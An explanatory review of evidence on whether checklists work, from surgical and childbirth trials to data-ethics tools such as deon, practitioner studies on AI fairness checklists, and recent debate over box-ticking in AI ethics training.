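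A much larger study found almost no change. Ontario's government had begun to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before the checklists were introduced with a similar number afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

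One possible reason for the difference is that the eight hospitals had more to gain, especially the four in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer ones, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because complications fell significantly in both groups.

The way hospitals adopted the checklist probably mattered too. Each of the eight had a local leader, support from management and a visit from the main researchers, who also pointed out where its care had been deficient. Most of the Ontario hospitals offered some training, but they were responding to a government policy, and Urbach and colleagues noted that staff may use a checklist less well when they have no choice. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. If those reports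 are accurate, nearly universal use brought no clear benefit to patients. Staff may sometimes have ticked the boxes without doing the thinking or the work behind them.

Both studies compared hospitals with themselves at an earlier date and had no control group, so the results could reflect other changes over the same months, such as new staff or a different mix of patients. A randomised trial deals with this problem by leaving to chance who gets the checklist, or who gets it first. Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran one in two Norwegian hospitals, introducing the surgical checklist to one specialty after another in random order. In 2015 they reported that complications had fallen from 19.9% to 11.5%. The Ontario results therefore do not show that surgical checklists fail in general.

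### A randomised trial in childbirth

The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh was far larger. Katherine Semrau and colleagues, again including Gawande, published it in December 2017, seven months before the essay. They randomly divided 120 health facilities into two groups and gave one a childbirth checklist with eight months of coaching. After two months, birth attendants in that group carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in the other group. After a year, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

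But mothers and babies were no better off. Within a week of the birth, 15.1% of cases in the checklist group involved a death or a serious maternal complication, compared with 15.3% in the other group. The checklist and coaching changed what staff did, but either the change was too small or the remaining dangers had other causes, perhaps a lack of skills or equipment.

A data team could likewise run every test on its checklist but lack the data or authority to fix the problems it finds. The drop after the coaching ended is also a reason for companies not to expect a checklist to keep working by itself.

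### How far the comparison with surgery goes

Many items on the surgical checklist are acts that another person can verify. A nurse confirms aloud that the sponge count is complete, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the hour before the incision. It is much harder to verify that training data are "fair and representative". If 30% of a lender's past applicants were women, training data with the same percentage represent the lender's customers well but the adult population badly. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the same data are representative.

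The surgical checklist is also less simple than the essay makes it sound. Before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon talks through the critical steps and anything unexpected that might happen. These open-ended prompts for conversation are closer to the British government's 46 questions than to "have we done this?", and they may be an important reason the list works. Urbach and colleagues observed that only programmes with team training or a wider set of safety measures had matched the results of the eight hospitals. If the conversation does matter, a team that goes through the thirteen questions together would get more out of them than an engineer who ticks the boxes alone.

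Surgeons also have the advantage of usually finding out what happened to the patient. Haynes and colleagues could count deaths and complications for up to 30 days after each operation. A company that wrongly refuses someone a loan may never learn of the mistake, and it has no obvious equivalent of a death rate for judging whether its ethics checklist is working.

Researchers can still test whether a document helps people notice a problem. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd tested datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. She asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working on a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This gives the essay some support, since a datasheet, like a checklist, directs an engineer's attention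 to specific questions about the data. But the group was small, and noticing a problem is easier than delaying a release because of it. The engineers also read answers someone else had written, while a team using a checklist has to find its own.

None of these experiments directly compares an oath with a checklist. A version of Boyd's experiment could make that comparison. Researchers would give teams the same flawed dataset and randomly assign each team to swear an oath, work through the thirteen questions, do both or do neither. They would then count how many teams found the flaw and how many released the product anyway.

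## How data and AI teams use ethics checklists

Within weeks of the essay, DrivenData, a company that does data science for social impact organisations, began turning the essay's idea into software. Emily Miller and Peter Bull presented the resulting free tool, deon, in Data Engineering Podcast's *Of Checklists, Ethics, and Data with Emily Miller and Peter Bull* (2018). According to DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, the name is Greek for duty and the essay "heavily inspired" the tool's checklist.

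### deon

A data scientist starting a project can use the command-line tool deon to create a file called ETHICS.md containing an ethics checklist, with a single command. Deon can also add the checklist to the end of an existing analysis. This keeps the checklist with the code, where anyone working on the project will see it. A team can also use its own checklist.

The standard list has 21 items, which follow a project through five stages from collecting the data to deploying the model. They overlap a good deal with the essay's thirteen questions, but there are some differences:

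| Subject | The essay | deon |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | From users | From any human subjects, who must actively opt in |
| People affected | No question | Talk to affected communities and experts |
| Data on race, gender and so on | No question | Consider collecting it, so that the team can test for bias |
| Deletion | No question | A way for people to have their data removed, and a plan to delete old data |
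| Documentation | No question | A well-documented, reproducible analysis |
| The team's own diversity | One question | No item |
| Redress | A mechanism for it | A discussion with the organisation about how to respond |

deon closes several gaps in the essay's list, including the one that matters most to Eubanks, the absence of the people affected. Its item on race and gender also reverses the line in the draft Community Principles that would have had data scientists remove such data. On redress, however, deon is weaker than the essay. A team with no means of compensating anyone can truthfully tick that it has discussed a plan.

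DrivenData describes most of the items on its checklist as prompts for discussion, because a general list cannot include an instruction to drop a particular variable. But all 21 items are worded so that a hurried team could answer yes to all of them in a couple of minutes.

DrivenData pairs the checklist items with real cases, and *Data ethics in the real world* explains that these include both failures and trade-offs that people handled well. Anyone who proposes a new item has to supply a published example of real, concrete harm. The examples are meant to connect principles with human experience. The students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal in McNamara's experiment give this a little support. The drawback is that a new danger can't be added to the list until it has hurt somebody and an account of it has been published.

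It is hard to tell how many teams use deon. In spring 2025 its code had 292 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 52 copies, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code had last been changed in July 2024. DrivenData's site has since added instructions for a newer installation tool, so someone still seems to maintain it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance has listed deon as a verified digital public good since May 2024, but the listing is not evidence that teams use it.

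Bull himself no longer thinks deon is enough. In *Data Tornadoes*, a post that seems to date from 2023, he wrote that its approach "fails to meet the moment". He and Miller had counted on a fairly small community of data scientists who would pass good habits on to one another. Since ChatGPT, start-ups with no background in machine learning have been building products on other companies' models, and they are unlikely to come across deon. Bull now wants governance policies inside companies, watchdogs, expert journalists and regulation "with actual teeth", similar to the backing O'Neil wanted for an oath. He does not say the checklist failed the data scientists who used it, but he gives no evidence that it helped them.

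### What practitioners wanted and feared

Loukides, Mason and Patil judged from their own experience how developers would react to a checklist. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues asked 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies about fairness checklists. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there.

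The researchers began with 14 interviews, in which they showed people a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, they drafted a fairness checklist with six stages, from the first idea for a system to its later development, each with six to fourteen items. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people put notes on items they would change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the list after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of good and bad ways a company might introduce it.

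The practitioners described companies where fairness depended on whoever happened to care about it. An engineer might notice a problem by chance and fix it with a colleague at the next desk. People who regularly raised problems risked becoming what one called an "annoying squeaky wheel", and some worried about their careers.

Most practitioners liked the idea of a checklist. Some were afraid of missing something because they did not know what to ask, which is the problem the essay meant to address. Others wanted a list because it would make fairness an official part of the job. One said that when time is short, the first things to go are "the ones that aren't official processes". A checklist could also protect people who hold up a release, since they would be following a procedure and not just making trouble. One participant had seen this with accessibility for disabled users. Teams used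 to release products despite accessibility problems, but after the company introduced formal checks, those problems came to "definitely block shipping". The essay had proposed the andon cord as a separate safeguard, but these practitioners hoped that a checklist would itself provide some of the power to stop a release.

They also feared box-ticking, which may have been the problem in Ontario's hospitals. One recalled people who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Another warned that any item with a numerical target would be "easy to game". Madaio and colleagues therefore set no thresholds and let teams define their own fairness criteria. That leaves no fixed number to game, but the payments company in the fraud example could still choose a criterion that its model already met.

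Participants expected particular trouble consulting the people a system affects and monitoring its fairness after release. Most lacked the resources or methods for consultation. After release, product teams typically tracked revenue, speed and the number of users, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. Acting on the essay's one-line question about model drift therefore takes more work than its length suggests.

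Madaio and colleagues concluded that checklists are useful only if they fit a team's existing workflow and the company's culture supports them. Participants wanted leaders to make fairness a priority, and some wanted companies to judge teams partly on it. One product manager imagined a vice-president looking at a quarterly chart of red, yellow and green scores.

The study is good evidence of why a team might ignore a checklist, but not that a checklist reduces harm. The participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through acquaintances, and probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues. They were also commenting on a draft rather than on the results of using it. To find out whether the checklist reduced harm, researchers would have had to compare measures such as error rates or complaints between teams with and without it.

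### Yes-or-no questions, pilots and structural engineers

Most ethics checklists, including the essay's, consist largely of yes-or-no questions. Madaio and colleagues object that this makes complex decisions look like "a deceptively simple compliance process". Such questions suit procedures everyone already agrees on, such as a security inspection of software. People disagree about what fairness means, so a team may have no agreed action to confirm. Many items on the researchers' own list therefore begin with verbs like "scrutinize" and have teams weigh expected benefits against possible harms to different groups.

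The essay's point about evasion is still reasonable, since any team can say it has scrutinised something. The better form probably depends on the item. A yes-or-no question works for checking whether a team can shut its software down, but not for checking whether the training data is fair.

Madaio and colleagues also draw a warning from aviation. Checklists were already widespread there in the 1980s, but a series of airliners crashed because crews had misused them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several items together, and so missed critical actions. Researchers recommended that one pilot read each item aloud and the other confirm it, and that airlines be free to adapt the lists. Much like those airlines, a data team that installs deon and leaves the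 standard list unchanged is relying on a checklist that someone else wrote and that may not fit its procedures.

They think structural engineering offers a better model. Its checklists make sure that the people on a project have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. A lender's data team that followed this model would tick an item once it had talked to loan officers and applicants about who might be wrongly refused a loan, without having to certify that its data were fair.

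This proposal is attractive but has very little evidence behind it. Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any research has examined whether structural engineering checklists work, and that most of it is limited to simulations. Surgical checklists, which also prompt conversation, have at least been tested in trials.

### The work of adapting a list

The researchers had urged teams to adapt the fairness checklist, just as DrivenData urges teams to adapt deon. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what adapting a checklist involves, with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Three of the practitioners had already used the fairness checklist and one had used deon.

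Teams adapting a general checklist had to plan, find resources and persuade colleagues and managers, and employers tend not to recognise or value this as part of the work on responsible AI. Arguing over what an item means for its own product may help a team develop a shared vocabulary for fairness. But it was not always clear who should own the process, and without an owner, nobody is accountable for the result.

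A team that adapts a checklist carelessly can leave out sections it needs. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that filled in a documentation template for one dataset, then reused its version for another dataset it believed to be similar. That version lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset. Adapting deon also takes someone who can use its command line or the code-sharing site GitHub, which leaves out many of the people who ought to have a say.

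Some organisations instead base their checklists on their own circumstances. Spotify's researchers wrote one for bias in music recommendations, and Barry, in *Data Ethics Checklist*, answered critics of one he had co-written for Seattle Children's Hospital. Such lists are likely to fit better, but writing them takes more work than copying thirteen questions from an essay. The 2024 study was about that work, so it too does not show whether the adapted checklists made any system fairer.

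### When each team builds only one part

A checklist also depends on its users being able to answer the questions. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often did not think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer. Each worked on one module of a larger product and took responsibility only for that module.

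In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Widder compared this to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in sweatshops because a subcontractor ran them. Engineers may not know how others collected the data they use, or what customers will do with their software. For example, a start-up might build a tool for screening job applicants on a language model it rents from a larger company. The start-up can't say whether the training data were representative, and the larger company can't say how rejected applicants will get redress. Each company could honestly mark the question it can't answer as not applicable.

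*Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, responds to this criticism by calling a checklist a productive first step that should not be the end goal. That is true, but it doesn't settle who answers the questions that two companies could each leave to the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment and attributes part of the problem to poor record-keeping along the chain. A more practical reply would be to give each question a named owner and have each supplier pass on its written answers with its product. The datasheets that Karen Boyd tested are one way to do this for data.

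Dividing responsibility among several teams or levels of management within a single company has a similar effect, because no one person has to answer for a bad outcome. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists this among nine conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. Going through a checklist together only partly solves the problem, because the team may not include anyone with the power to act on the items.

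### The risk of speaking up

Staff whose job is AI ethics often lack the authority to require anything of their colleagues. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because, without that authority, they had to win colleagues over one by one.

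Launch dates and business targets usually took priority over their concerns, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. An intern had three bosses in three months. One man left his company because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem emerged around a launch, and he saw no protection for himself. Women and people from minority groups often felt more pressure to speak up and took a greater risk when they did.

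A checklist does not make it safe to object. An engineer who refuses to tick a box the day before launch may suffer for it as much as one who complains without a list. The interviewees therefore had mixed feelings about checklists, but they gave a reason for using them that the essay does not. An answer on a form can alert expert reviewers, who then take the matter up with the team. A few interviewees described companies that require an impact assessment at the start of a project and send sensitive cases to a committee. Concerns then reach reviewers through a routine process, which depends less on one employee's courage.

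The interviews may give too mild or too harsh a picture. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. They also wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

More recent criticism has focused on box-ticking. *Ethics is not a 15-minute box-ticking exercise*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), argues that ethical assessment needs time and sensitivity to context, and that people with little training may not see what a checklist leaves out. It also argues for repeating the assessment throughout a system's life, which was already part of the essay's proposal. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) respond to critical works including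 *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a 2025 review by Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena.

An exchange of letters in a medical law journal raised the narrower problem of how to weigh checklist items that have no yes-or-no answer. Etienne Aucouturier and Alexei Grinbaum had published a two-page checklist for training people to review AI in healthcare, in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025). In *Broadening Ethical and Social Perspectives for AI in Healthcare* (2026), Kinoshita, Wang and colleagues asked how a research ethics committee should weigh such items when it must reach a decision, and pointed to attempts to score people's ethical concerns numerically.

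Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2026), in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, replied that a score might help a group to agree but must never be the final word. They see a checklist as an aid to reflection and dialogue. In their experience, a group usually needs only an hour to list five to ten questions relevant to a case. Such a list is useful for starting a discussion, but the committee still has to decide whether to approve the project.

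Other researchers still want checklists to certify results. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes a questionnaire for each ethical principle, modeled on clinical research, to audit whether an AI system complies with it. Such an audit could be stricter than a conversation, but only if someone independent checks the answers.

In October 2026, Prégent and Grinbaum took the opposite approach, using a checklist to start a discussion and telling trainees that it is incomplete. In a three-hour session, small groups read a case, pick out its most serious problems and choose up to eight remedies from a long list. In one case, a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance outside a hospital, and in another, a taxi drives away from an airport with a passenger's medication in the boot. The limit forces groups to set priorities and defend them.

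The checklist looks quite conventional. The version for designers has 21 questions, such as whether there are safeguards against cyberattacks, and a team could answer nearly all of them with yes or no. The discussion comes from the group, the case and the trainer, so a team could probably have a similar one using deon or the essay's thirteen questions.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the method in eleven sessions between April and October 2026. Participants found ethical problems easily but struggled to find remedies, and the essay's list also helps least with that step. Engineers tended to focus on one technical fault, while people with legal training looked first at privacy and discrimination. An engineer who completes a checklist alone would therefore probably miss problems that a mixed group would catch.

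Of the 432 participants, 250 were engineering students in a single pilot, and only 15 were in the session for AI researchers and engineers. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what anyone learned, and they leave it to future studies to test whether the training helps people deal with ethical problems in real systems. The exercises also steer participants towards improving a system. Participants who can explain why no remedy would be enough may instead conclude that nobody should build it, but at work they would have to make that case to an employer without a trainer present.
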